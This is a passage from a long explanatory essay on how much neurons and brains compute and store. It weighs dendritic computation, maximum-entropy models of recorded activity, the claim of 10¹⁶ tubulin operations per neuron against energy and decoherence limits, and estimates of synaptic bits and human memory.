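The method works badly on a cell that either spikes or doesn't, because a tiny change to one synapse usually makes no difference to the output. A surrogate network avoids this problem because its prediction shifts slightly with every change in its input. The group therefore trained a deep network to imitate the cell with millisecond precision and used it to work out how the error depends on each synapse. They could then adjust the strength of the detailed model's synapses and their position on the dendritic tree.

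The position of synapses matters because it determines which inputs can amplify one another. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, illustrates this with a toy cell that approximates a formula containing three products, each of two inputs. A plain weighted sum had a mean squared error of 0.0437. Three nonlinear branches with randomly placed synapses reduced it to 0.0393, and placing each pair of inputs together on those branches lowered it to 0.0309. Dehghani chose a formula that suits branches, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real tasks, but the comparison separates the effect of placement from that of having more synapses.

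After training, the layer 5 model could classify natural images and sounds, and did significantly better than a point neuron and a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved XOR, random logical functions and ten-bit parity, which requires determining whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. Dehghani is less enthusiastic and calls its performance on XOR and parity "reasonable". As the tasks got harder, the model used nonlinear responses in more of its dendrites. Performance fell markedly when the group removed the NMDA receptors or other voltage-dependent mechanisms, or collapsed the dendritic tree. These ablations are good evidence that the model's success came from its dendrites and not merely from its thousands of adjustable synapses.

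Parity is hard for its size because changing any one input reverses the answer, so knowing only some of the inputs doesn't help predict it. Yet a small network can compute it. In the textbook solution that cybertronai gives, the first of ten hidden units responds when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on up to all ten. An output unit then alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. This network has 11 units and 110 weights, and uses about 220 FLOP per answer. By comparison, the convolutional network that imitated a layer 5 cell had about ten million parameters.

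A task that a neuron can perform gives a lower bound on its abilities, since it might manage much harder ones, while a successful imitation gives an upper bound. Neither number is therefore the neuron's true size. The task is more relevant to AI design, but doing better than one point neuron is an undemanding standard.

The result also depends on how the cell learned. *What can a neuron compute* shows that a good arrangement of synapses exists, but a living cell would have to find it without a digital twin. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* trained the same layer 5 model that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated, using the perceptron rule, an old method for training a single artificial unit by adjusting its weights after each wrong answer. Despite its many active channels, the detailed cell performed only about as well as a point neuron. The two results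 are compatible, because the tasks differed and the perceptron-trained cell had only excitatory synapses, but the contrast suggests that a neuron needs a suitable way of learning before its dendrites are of much use.

No cell is known to run backpropagation. Whether the neocortex as a whole uses it is "a major outstanding question", according to *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang, Flores and colleagues, 2026), which explores one way the cortex might approximate it. The brain does have signals that could guide learning. Chemicals such as dopamine reinforce connections, but they carry the same signal to large groups of neurons. MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* describes research by Mark Harnett's laboratory on signals specific to individual neurons. TwinProp requires even more specific signals, because it determines how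 every synapse within one cell should change.

In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, Bicknell and Häusser (2021) derived a learning rule from cable theory, the mathematics of how voltage spreads along a branch. Single simulated neurons that used the rule learned tasks usually thought to need a network, by changing only the strengths of their synapses. A simulated neuron can therefore make use of its dendrites without backpropagation through a surrogate, though it remains open whether real synapses follow such a rule.

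### Dendrites in running mice

Researchers had studied dendrites in lab-grown neurons and brain slices for decades, but could rarely watch them at work in an animal. One difficulty, as The Transmitter explains, is that a spike from the cell body can travel back into the dendrites, so activity in a branch may only reflect the cell's output. In the study behind the Scientific American article, *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons*, Noguchi and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using very fast three-dimensional imaging to record voltage along the dendrites and in the cell bodies of mouse neurons at the same time, in live animals. Attila Losonczy of UT Southwestern led the team.

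The cells were in CA3, part of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Many of them are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular place. The mice ran through a virtual environment and got a sip of water at certain spots. The team compared the places where each dendrite was active with the places where its cell body was active.

Scientific American reports that in a familiar environment the dendrites mostly matched the cell body. When the team moved the reward, the cell body adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept traces of their earlier activity. In a new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location first, and the cell body did so only after the mouse had explored repeatedly.

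"Independent" here means that a dendrite's activity can vary with the animal's position differently from the cell body's activity, so dendrites do not only repeat the cell's spikes. This is a weaker claim than "minicomputers", UT Southwestern's word, because the recordings do not show a branch taking in known inputs and solving a task. They also do not show that the rest of the brain uses what the branch does on its own.

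The AZoLifeSciences headline *Individual Brain Cells Store Long-Term Memories Utilizing Independent Dendrites* (2026) presents memory storage as established, but Losonczy only raised the possibility that dendrites serve as local "memory devices". He also told Scientific American he suspects that the branching structure gives the brain more computing power than having more neurons would, but the experiment did not compare the two. The experiment covered one type of cell, and the team is now testing neurons from a part of the hippocampus with a different pattern of inputs.

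### How far a weighted sum goes in living brains

An analysis of other recordings suggests the opposite. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) asked how well a neuron's activity can be predicted from other recorded neurons if each contributes separately and combinations have no additional effect. The paper was published in *Nature Physics* in 2026.

Lynn divided each recording into short frames and noted whether each cell was active. For a chosen cell, he measured how its activity goes together with that of each other cell, and then built the model that matches those pairwise relations but is otherwise as random as possible. Physicists call this a maximum-entropy model. It turns out to be the ordinary artificial unit again:

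chance that the cell is active = σ(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

The function σ turns any sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

He scored the model by entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A cell that is active in 5% of frames has an entropy of about 0.29 bits per frame if nothing else is known. If knowing the activity of the other cells reduces that to 0.03 bits, they explain about 90% of it. The model would explain all the entropy of a cell that computes AND or OR without errors, but none for a cell that computes XOR on two random inputs, because neither input alone gives any information about the output.

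In a recording of 1,485 cells in the mouse hippocampus, the model explained more than 90% of the entropy of the median cell, using 214 other cells as inputs. Fifteen inputs explained half. In the mouse visual cortex, 108 inputs out of more than 11,000 cells explained 91%, and in the roundworm *C. elegans*, five inputs explained 62%. The model also correctly predicted 99.85% of the relations among a hippocampal cell and two others, although it had not used these relations. Lynn concludes that simple artificial units describe most neurons, despite the neurons' biological detail.

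The method has low time resolution. It uses calcium imaging, which measures a cell's activity indirectly and slowly, in frames lasting a thirtieth of a second for the hippocampus and two-thirds of a second for the visual cortex. Inputs that arrive in a particular order along a branch within a few milliseconds would all fall in the same frame.

A more serious problem is that the model's inputs are the recorded cells that best predict the target neuron, and Lynn did not know which of them connect to it. If a neuron and its neighbour, C, both compute XOR on the same inputs, A and B, then C alone predicts the neuron perfectly with a single weight, and the neuron would count as simple in the analysis. Lynn's results suggest cases like this could be common. His model neurons could lose nearly 90% of their inputs with little effect on the prediction, which means the same information is present in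 many cells. He acknowledges that the weights may reflect shared influences from unrecorded neurons instead of synapses.

Safaai and Sabatini (2026) raised another objection in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, which Dehghani summarises. Cells are silent most of the time, so many combinations of inputs hardly ever occur. If the two inputs of an XOR cell are almost never on together, its behaviour is nearly impossible to tell from OR, which a weighted sum fits well. Safaai and Sabatini kept each cell's measured response to every input pattern and changed only how much each pattern counted in the fit. In hippocampal recordings, the median share of the explanation they could credit to separate inputs was 75% with the real frequencies, 68% when they treated the inputs as independent, and 46% with balanced weights.

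Dehghani replies to Lynn that a neuron's apparent simplicity depends on the scale at which someone measures it, much as the length of a coastline depends on the ruler. His example is a cell with two branches and three inputs on each branch, each on half the time. The cell fires with a probability of 6%, plus 40 percentage points for each branch whose three inputs are all on. An observer who sees every input can explain only 55% of the predictable part of the output by treating the inputs separately. If the observer sees only a total for each branch, capped at two, the share rises to 96%, and it reaches 100% if the observer sees only the average of the two totals. The cell hasn't changed, but the observer can no longer tell two active inputs from three, which is the difference the cell responds to. Most of the predictable information is also lost, falling from 0.157 bits to 0.024.

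This example alone doesn't undermine Lynn's 90%, and Dehghani doesn't claim that it does. Lynn measured how much of the cell's total uncertainty a model explains, not just how much of the part an observer could predict. By his measure, the toy cell would score less than 14% at every scale. Dehghani also proves a result in Lynn's favour. If a model explains more than 90% of the uncertainty, no hidden variable, in a dendrite or elsewhere, can add more than the remaining tenth to the prediction of the same output under the same conditions.

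Only the reply's point about cells like C holds up. Every recorded neuron has already combined its own inputs, perhaps nonlinearly, so a simple relation between recorded neurons can hide a complicated one between a neuron and its synapses. Lynn's result is good evidence that point neurons can describe which cells are active together in these recordings, but researchers can learn little from it about how a cell turns synaptic input into spikes. For that, they would have to record a neuron's actual inputs, or interfere with single branches and see whether the simple description still holds.

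### Capacity and use

A neuron's useful function may be much simpler than its full behaviour. The transistors in the pocket calculator have complicated physics, but the calculator uses them only as on-off switches. Dendrites might be similar. A cell needs long branches just to reach thousands of axons, and voltage-dependent channels may simply help distant signals reach the cell body. On this view, the complicated responses that made the surrogate networks large are side effects, and random input evokes responses that seldom occur in normal life. Lauditi and colleagues' low-threshold cells and the layer 5 model trained with the perceptron rule show that a neuron with elaborate dendrites can end up functioning as a point neuron.

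The comparison with a transistor has a weakness. Engineers design circuits so that only the switching matters, because they want to understand and combine the parts. Neurons evolved without that constraint, so they could use any reliable side effect. Losonczy argues that neurons would be unlikely to use so much energy maintaining their branches if these were mere cables. That isn't conclusive, since cables also need maintaining, but the TwinProp ablations show that the nonlinear responses are at least usable for computation.

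A neuron's useful function includes learning. A weighted sum that predicts a cell's spikes doesn't explain how the weights are set. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, note that voltages in dendrites contribute to changes in synapses, and Dehghani cites evidence that calcium spikes in single branches control lasting changes there. A neuron could therefore respond almost like a point neuron at any given moment and still need its dendrites to learn the right weights. When the mice were in a new environment, some dendrites changed before the cell body did, which fits this idea.

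If dendrites mainly help neurons learn, the case for building AI from complex units is weaker in one respect, since artificial networks already have an effective way to set their weights. But the mouse results don't yet show what dendrites are for, because an early change in a branch may not cause the later change in the cell body. Researchers could test this by silencing those branches while a mouse explores a new place. If the cell body learned the place just as fast without them, their early activity would be part of the cell's behaviour but not part of its function.

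## The claim that a neuron is a supercomputer

The work on dendrites does not support the claim that a neuron has the power of a supercomputer. A network that uses about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s can imitate the simulated layer 5 cell, and an ordinary laptop could run thousands of such networks. The far larger figures come from counting events among proteins inside the cell. *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will* (Hameroff, 2012) puts the potential capacity of one neuron at 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times the figure Hameroff gave on Digital Podcast. If each operation counted as one FLOP, 40 neurons would match the supercomputer Fugaku.

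### Counting tubulins

The proteins are tubulins, which join together to form microtubules, hollow tubes 25 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. Microtubules give a cell its shape and act as tracks along which other proteins carry supplies to distant synapses. Hameroff proposes that they also compute. Each tubulin would switch between two states, like a bit, under the influence of its six neighbours in the wall of the tube. He counts each switch as one operation:

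10⁹ tubulins in a neuron × 10⁷ switches a second = 10¹⁶ operations a second.

His 2001 article on Writings by Ray Kurzweil had already reached the same product from different factors, multiplying 10⁷ tubulins by 10⁹ switches a second. The agreement doesn't confirm the figure, because each factor differs a hundredfold between the two articles and the differences happen to cancel. Totals for the whole brain vary more. The New Atlantis reported 10²⁵ operations a second from Hameroff's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, while Tuszynski gives 10²⁸.

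Biochemists can measure how much tubulin a cell contains, so the first factor has some basis in data. The switching rate is an assumption. In 2001 it came from models that proposed switching within nanoseconds. In 2012 Hameroff gave 10 million a second as an example. Experimenters had reported that microtubules resonate at frequencies from 10,000 to 10 million a second, and his figure is the top of that range. The bottom would give 10¹³ operations. OMCAN's *Neuroscience needs a revolution* now claims resonances from hertz to terahertz, which would give anything from 10⁹ to 10²¹ operations.

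A resonance also differs from a switching rate because it is a frequency at which an object responds strongly when something drives it. A wine glass may ring at several hundred hertz, but its molecules move together, so they don't each perform several hundred operations a second. If the tubulins in a microtubule also move together, the whole tube holds one bit at a time instead of thousands.

Other authors sometimes omit these qualifications when they repeat the number. *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* gives it as "at least" 10¹⁶ additional operations a second in each neuron, though Hameroff had presented it as a potential capacity based on an example.

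### The energy budget of a neuron

Engineers are drawn to the idea partly because the brain uses so little energy. Neven, a Google researcher, said in Discover's *Can Quantum Physics Explain Consciousness?* that he found it remarkable what the brain does on "just a spoonful of sugar a day". But that low energy use also makes 10¹⁶ operations hard to believe.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least

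E = kT ln 2

as heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. Erasing a bit leaves one possible state where there were two. This makes the device more orderly, so its surroundings must become more disordered by at least as much. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A brain that uses 20 watts and has 86 billion neurons has about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts for each neuron, enough to erase at most 8 × 10¹⁰ bits a second. If each of Hameroff's operations erased a bit, a neuron would have enough power for only one in 130,000 of them, and a brain that performed them all would need at least 2.5 million watts.

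The practical limit is lower, since neurons also use energy to pump ions across their membranes and molecules rarely work at the theoretical minimum. Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* describes protein assembly as very efficient because adding one amino acid takes within ten times Landauer's minimum energy. At ten times the minimum, a neuron would have enough energy for 8 × 10⁹ steps a second. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) gives a similar upper bound of 6 × 10⁹ bits a second for a neuron that works without quantum effects.

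Landauer's limit applies to losing information, not to switching, so a computation can avoid it by using steps that lose no information. An XOR gate turns two bits into one, so its output isn't enough to work out its inputs. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information and has no minimum energy use. In principle, any computation can run entirely on reversible steps like NOT, though it needs extra steps. To perform 10¹⁶ switches within its energy budget, a neuron could lose no more than one bit in every 130,000 switches. Errors count towards that total, since correcting an error means erasing it. Tubulins would have to be this reliable in a warm, crowded cell where other molecules constantly collide with them.

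Hameroff and Penrose (2014) accept in *Consciousness in the universe* that changes in a protein's shape "require energy and generate heat". Their theory, Orch OR, originally used two shapes of the protein tubulin as the two values of a bit. It now uses the state of tubulin's electric dipole, the separation between its positive and negative charge. Switching may now take less energy, but the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is the same.

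Quantum computation might also avoid Landauer's limit, since its steps are reversible until a measurement or collapse produces a definite result. In Orch OR, tubulins compute in a quantum state for about 25 milliseconds and then collapse, some 40 times a second. If each collapse erases one bit for each of 10⁹ tubulins, the neuron would erase 4 × 10¹⁰ bits a second, about half the maximum its energy supply allows. It could then perform 10¹⁶ operations a second without breaking the limit, but each tubulin would have to go through 250,000 steps between collapses without disturbance from its surroundings. The estimate therefore depends on whether quantum states in a neuron can last for 25 milliseconds.

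### How long quantum states last

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of two states. It loses the superposition when its surroundings respond differently to the two states, a process called decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. About a million sodium ions would be on both sides of the neuron's membrane at once, and one collision with another molecule could reveal which side an ion was on.

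Tegmark considered a microtubule in which a kink, a moving boundary between stretches of opposite electrical polarity, is in two places at once. The nearest ion alone would end this superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. At 10 million switches a second, each switch takes about a million times as long.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed with Tegmark about firing neurons but replied that he had analysed the wrong model of microtubules. He had modelled kinks in superposition, whereas Orch OR has single tubulins in superposition. He had also assumed a separation of at least 24 nanometres, but in Orch OR the two positions of each atomic nucleus are only about the width of a nucleus apart. Hagan and colleagues changed this distance, treated tubulin as a dipole instead of a net charge, and allowed for water weakening the electric forces. With these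 changes, they estimated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, or 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if ordered water and a gel of the protein actin shielded the microtubules.

Without the shielding, even the corrected times are 250 to 2,500 times shorter than 25 milliseconds. Most of the increase over Tegmark's result comes from the distance, which Hagan and colleagues made about ten million times smaller, because their formula lengthens the superposition in the same proportion. Such a small distance is a problem for the theory. A displacement that hardly affects nearby ions should hardly affect neighbouring tubulins either, and tubulins have to affect one another to compute.

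Hagan and colleagues also objected that, under Tegmark's formula, superpositions disappear faster at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters observe. *Quantum Models of Mind* found that this criticism makes a mistake about the temperature range. The more serious objection to Tegmark's result is therefore the one about his choice of model.

Measurements haven't settled the dispute. According to Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan reported apparent quantum coherence of up to 100 microseconds in single microtubules. The article compares this evidence to the evidence for homeopathy. Even if the result is right, 100 microseconds is 250 times shorter than the theory requires. The article also cites a more basic objection by Reimers and colleagues, who argue that nobody can take the theory seriously until it specifies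 which quantum states serve as bits and explains how they become linked.

There is better evidence for a different quantum effect, superradiance, in which many molecules share the energy of one photon and can release it faster than a single molecule would. *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) describes experiments by Kurian's group on protein fibres containing tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. The group measured how much of the absorbed light the fibres re-emitted, and found signs of superradiance in water at room temperature.

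This is good evidence against the view that warm, wet cells rule out all quantum effects. But superradiant states last about a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds) or less, which is closer to Tegmark's estimate for microtubules than to 25 milliseconds. Kurian's group has calculated, but not measured, far longer lifetimes for states that release light unusually slowly.

### An upper bound for all life

Kurian uses the speed of superradiance to estimate how much computing life could do. He allows up to 10¹³ operations a second for the bundle of protein fibres in one axon, compared with about 1,000 for a neuron that computes only with spikes. He then assumes 100 such fibres in each complex cell on Earth, multiplies by the number of cells and the age of the planet, and concludes that life can have performed at most about 10⁶⁰ operations. His stated inputs multiply to a little under 10⁵⁹, so the upper bound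 is generous by a factor of about ten. ZME Science reported this maximum as an actual total, writing that life "has performed" approximately that many operations.

Energy is a problem here too. An ultraviolet photon of the kind Kurian considers carries about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A neuron that spent all its energy on such photons could make about 300 million a second, far fewer than 10¹³. By Kurian's own calculation, a human brain at maximum superradiance would exchange up to 100,000 watts with its surroundings, 5,000 times what a brain uses. A brain gets its energy from food and can't turn its mass into power, yet Kurian considers this exchange sustainable because it would take more than 30 years to turn over 0.1% of the energy in the brain's mass.

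Kurian's estimate also depends on his premise that all physical systems process information and therefore compute. He uses a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin that limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one state to a clearly different one. If all the energy in its mass counts, the theorem allows a one-kilogram stone about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is billions of times Kurian's rate for all life on Earth, although nobody can use a stone for arithmetic. He acknowledges that most of a system's energy is not available for logic, so the theorem gives an upper limit but little information about how much useful computing takes place.

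### Physical events and computations

A change in a molecule is part of a neuron's computing only if it depends on the neuron's inputs or past activity and affects what the neuron does. The transistors in the pocket calculator meet this condition. Pressing a key switches some of them, and forcing one into the wrong state can change the answer. The calculator's atoms also vibrate trillions of times a second, but the vibrations don't affect the answer. Counting tubulin switches doesn't show whether they meet the condition.

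The evidence that microtubules process information is mostly indirect. Hameroff points to *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that swims, avoids obstacles and finds food without any synapses. But membrane voltages and chemical reactions could produce this behaviour without any bits in tubulin. He also notes that damage to microtubules accompanies memory loss in Alzheimer's disease, but such damage would be harmful even if microtubules only carried supplies.

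*Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton* cites a demonstration of learning in a network of two microtubules, but the network was simulated, and its designers had made the tubulins act as bits. *Non-linearity, complexity, and quantization concepts in biology* still presents it as a hypothesis that microtubules compute and store memory.

Hameroff and Penrose have organised experiments to test their theory. The University of Arizona's *orch or* page describes a plan to look for quantum optical states in microtubules and see whether anaesthetics weaken them. According to the page, the theory would be effectively falsified if the states were absent or anaesthetics left them unchanged. We would learn less about computing power from a positive result, because an anaesthetic could weaken a quantum state that has no effect on the neuron's spikes.

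Hameroff comes closest to a link with behaviour when he cites a finding that, in awake animals, the voltage at which cortical neurons fire varies widely from one spike to the next. He suggests that microtubules could cause this variation, but ordinary noise or the recent activity of membrane channels could also cause it. To support his explanation, researchers would have to show that the state of the microtubules predicts the variation after accounting for these other causes.

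Lynn's recordings limit how large such an effect could be, at least over longer periods. If a hippocampal cell is active in 5% of frames and other cells explain 90% of the uncertainty about its activity, a hidden process inside it could add at most about one bit per second of information for predicting that activity. Microtubules could still affect the exact timing of spikes, which these recordings are too slow to capture, or help the cell learn.

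Even with spikes timed to the millisecond, a neuron sends out at most 1,000 bits a second, because in each millisecond it either fires or stays silent. Hameroff's estimate implies ten trillion operations for each of those bits. The spikes alone are no reason to expect so many operations, but they don't rule them out, since a computer can work for hours on a question with a yes-or-no answer.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a neuron the same synaptic input many times while changing the states of some of its tubulins, without disturbing the transport of supplies. If the spikes changed consistently, tubulin states would carry information that the cell uses, and researchers could check whether the animal's behaviour changed too. To support the figure of 10¹⁶ operations, they would also have to show that individual tubulins have separate effects and that a timing difference of a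 ten-millionth of a second matters.

Suppose instead that each microtubule acts as a single switch and only its state in each millisecond matters. A microtubule one thousandth of a millimetre long contains about 1,600 tubulins, so 10⁹ tubulins would make up about 600,000 switches. The neuron would then perform about 6 × 10⁸ operations a second, 16 million times fewer than Hameroff's estimate and well within its energy budget.

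## How much information a synapse or a brain can store

The petabyte claim also starts from the states of a tiny component, but unlike the tubulin count, it is based on a measurement. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured synapses in rat brains and concluded that each can store at least 4.7 bits. Multiplying a figure like this by the number of synapses in a human brain gives an estimate of its total storage capacity. Experiments on what people remember give a total hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

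### Counting the sizes of a synapse

Many synapses sit on spines, small knobs that stick out of a dendrite. A spine with a larger head generally has a stronger synapse, so the team used head volume as a stand-in for a direct measurement of synaptic strength.

If the same history of activity could leave a synapse at either of two sizes, the difference between those sizes records nothing about that history. The team therefore needed to know how precisely activity sets a synapse's size. They looked for pairs of spines on the same dendrite that receive input from the same axon. The two synapses in such a pair have received the same spikes and belong to the same stretch of the receiving cell, so they should end up the same size. Any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

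The tissue came from CA1, an area of the hippocampus, in three adult rats. The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of tissue from one rat. The block was six thousandths of a millimetre wide and contained 287 complete spines and ten usable pairs. The other two rats supplied seven more pairs, for a total of 17. The team left out a group of three synapses on one swelling of an axon, where the middle spine was larger than its neighbours.

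The volumes in a pair were nearly identical. Their coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, had a median of 0.083. For spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites it was 0.39. The largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest, so the number of sizes that fit into the range is

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.

Each size is about 17% larger than the one below it. The factor 1.015 comes from a convention in perception research, under which two sizes count as different if an ideal observer can tell them apart 69% of the time. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

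The sample was small, at 17 pairs, but Bartol and colleagues calculated that 17 random pairs would match as closely only once in 5,000 tries.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block of tissue using its ten pairs. They obtained a coefficient of variation of 0.12, which would give only 19 sizes in the 2015 formula. Much of the difference may come from their correction for small samples, which raises the standard deviation of two values by 41%.

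They also replaced the formula. They sorted 288 spines by volume and started a new group whenever a spine differed too much from the smallest in the current group. This produced 24 groups, with a standard error of 5.4. If all 24 sizes were equally common, they would give 4.59 bits. But the groups were not equally full, and rare sizes add little information, so the team's estimate was 4.1 bits, the same as for 17 equally common sizes.

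Samavat and colleagues write that the older method tends to overestimate the number of sizes because it fills in gaps where no spines were found. It is also sensitive to extremes, and adding one very large spine from an earlier sample raised its count from 26 to 39 but the newer method's only from 24 to 25. The number of bits is more stable because it is the logarithm of the number of sizes, so even 39 sizes hold only 5.3 bits. But the two results are not independent, since they come from overlapping teams and largely the same spines.

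The bigger differences are between parts of the brain. In the dentate gyrus, another area of the hippocampus, spines came in only five sizes, or 2 bits, according to *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*. Thirty minutes after researchers induced long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses, Samavat (2022) counted ten sizes, or 3 bits. The number of bits per synapse therefore varies even within the hippocampus.

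### From 4.7 bits to a petabyte

The storage capacity of a brain is estimated by multiplying the capacity of one synapse by the number of synapses. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, cites synapse counts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, also allowed for a wide range of reported counts, but he was estimating the storage needed for a map of every synapse, not the brain's own capacity. The table gives the brain's capacity in terabytes (10¹² bytes).

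| Bits per synapse | 10¹³ synapses | 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (dentate gyrus) | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| 4.1 (CA1, 2024 method) | 5.1 | 51 | 510 |
| 4.7 (CA1, 2015 method) | 5.9 | 59 | 590 |

None of these reaches a petabyte, which is 1,000 terabytes. Storing a petabyte would require 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses at 4.7 bits each. Yet Sejnowski, one of the researchers, based his petabyte claim on this work. In a statement reprinted in Futurism's *The Memory Capacity of Human Brain Could be 10 Times More*, he called that figure a tenfold increase on conservative estimates.

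The factor of ten may come from the number of synapse sizes, which Bartol told Times of San Diego (2016) was ten times higher than previously thought. But a synapse with ten times as many possible sizes does not store ten times as much information. If researchers had previously assumed two or three sizes, their estimate would have been 1 to 1.6 bits per synapse, and 4.7 bits is three to five times that.

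The multiplication also treats synapses as independent, although the two synapses in each of the experiment's matched pairs are not. Once the size of one spine in a pair is known, the size of the other adds almost no information, so the two together hold about 4.7 bits instead of 9.4. Such pairs are a small minority, but any other dependence between synapses would also lower the total. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) states that no framework existed for measuring the information in a network's connections, and derives formulas for single synapses, pairs and larger groups. The formulas are for a simplified model network, and applying them to a brain would require data on how its synapses vary together.

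A further assumption is that the brain can use every synapse size. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* notes that the logarithm of the number of states measures the information an ideal observer could read by inspecting each synapse directly. Neurons have only the spikes that synapses help to cause, and these are a poor guide to a synapse's size because a synapse often releases no chemicals when a spike arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one spike in ten needs about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike a second, to average out this randomness to the precision they had measured.

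Theorists therefore also measure capacity by how much a network can recall. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* divides the information in the retrieved patterns by the number of synapses. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) calculates the same kind of figure for networks whose synapses have only two strengths.

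The information a neuron can learn may be far less than an observer could read from its synapses. Lauditi and colleagues' point neuron, for example, can learn one yes-or-no answer, or one bit, per synapse, even if its weights can take any positive value. An observer who could read those weights exactly would find unlimited information in each. At one usable bit per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would store 12.5 terabytes.

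More synapse sizes may not add much usable memory. Synapses with a limited number of strengths gradually lose old memories as new ones overwrite them, but *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) found that, with about as many synapses per neuron as biologists observe, they can store about as much as synapses with continuous, unlimited strengths. If so, discovering that a synapse has 26 sizes instead of three changes the estimate of usable memory less than the multiplication suggests.

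The 59-terabyte estimate leaves out the information stored in which cells are connected, which would raise the total. Synapses appear and disappear, and if a new synapse could form on any of 1,000 cells, the choice of cell stores about 10 bits, more than twice as much as the synapse's size does. So 59 terabytes is a generous estimate of what synapse sizes alone could store, but it is not a strict maximum for the brain.

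### How much people learn

Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research (not the physicist Rolf Landauer), made his estimates without counting synapses. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates the information that adults have learned from experience at around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

According to Merkle, Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, the experimenters tested them with multiple-choice and other questions that even a vague memory could help to answer. They often gave the same test to people who had not studied the material, since anyone can get some answers right by guessing. Landauer used the difference between the groups to measure how much people had remembered, and divided this by the time spent studying to get a rate close to two bits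 a second for every kind of material. He also estimated the rate of forgetting, and how much information people need for tasks that depend on memory.

The best evidence for this rate is that it was similar across different materials, but a test measures only the memories it covers. Someone who picks a previously seen photograph out of a pair demonstrates at most one bit of memory, but might also remember the colour of a car in it. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle, and considers the total accurate only to within a factor of ten.

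The journal *Cognitive Science* published a response, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), and Landauer's reply. The reply's title states his position: *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. In 1986 he had already speculated that the brain's hardware could hold far more than people learn, and that this surplus might explain how flexibly they recall facts. He could therefore accept both his estimate and a capacity of 59 terabytes, which is about 470,000 times as large.

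### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a more recent estimate from behaviour, though of information rate rather than storage capacity. It surveys tasks from typing to solving Rubik's cubes and concludes that people do all of them at about 10 bits a second.

Their first example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. If the letters were random, each would carry 4.7 bits, because there are 26 letters, the same as the number of synapse sizes Bartol and colleagues found. The rate would then be 47 bits a second. But English is predictable, so the actual rate is lower. The authors told The Transmitter that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which works out to about 10 bits a second (log₂ 1,000).

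The calculation counts only differences that change the result of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that when someone types, the calculation counts which keys they hit but not how hard, because force doesn't change the text. It ignores blinks and twitches for the same reason.

Zheng and Meister compare these 10 bits a second with the roughly 10⁹ bits a second that enter the senses, a ratio of 100 million. The larger figure comes from the eye. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, which summarises the calculation, each light-sensitive cone cell can signal about 270 bits a second and one eye has six million cones, for a total of 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second.

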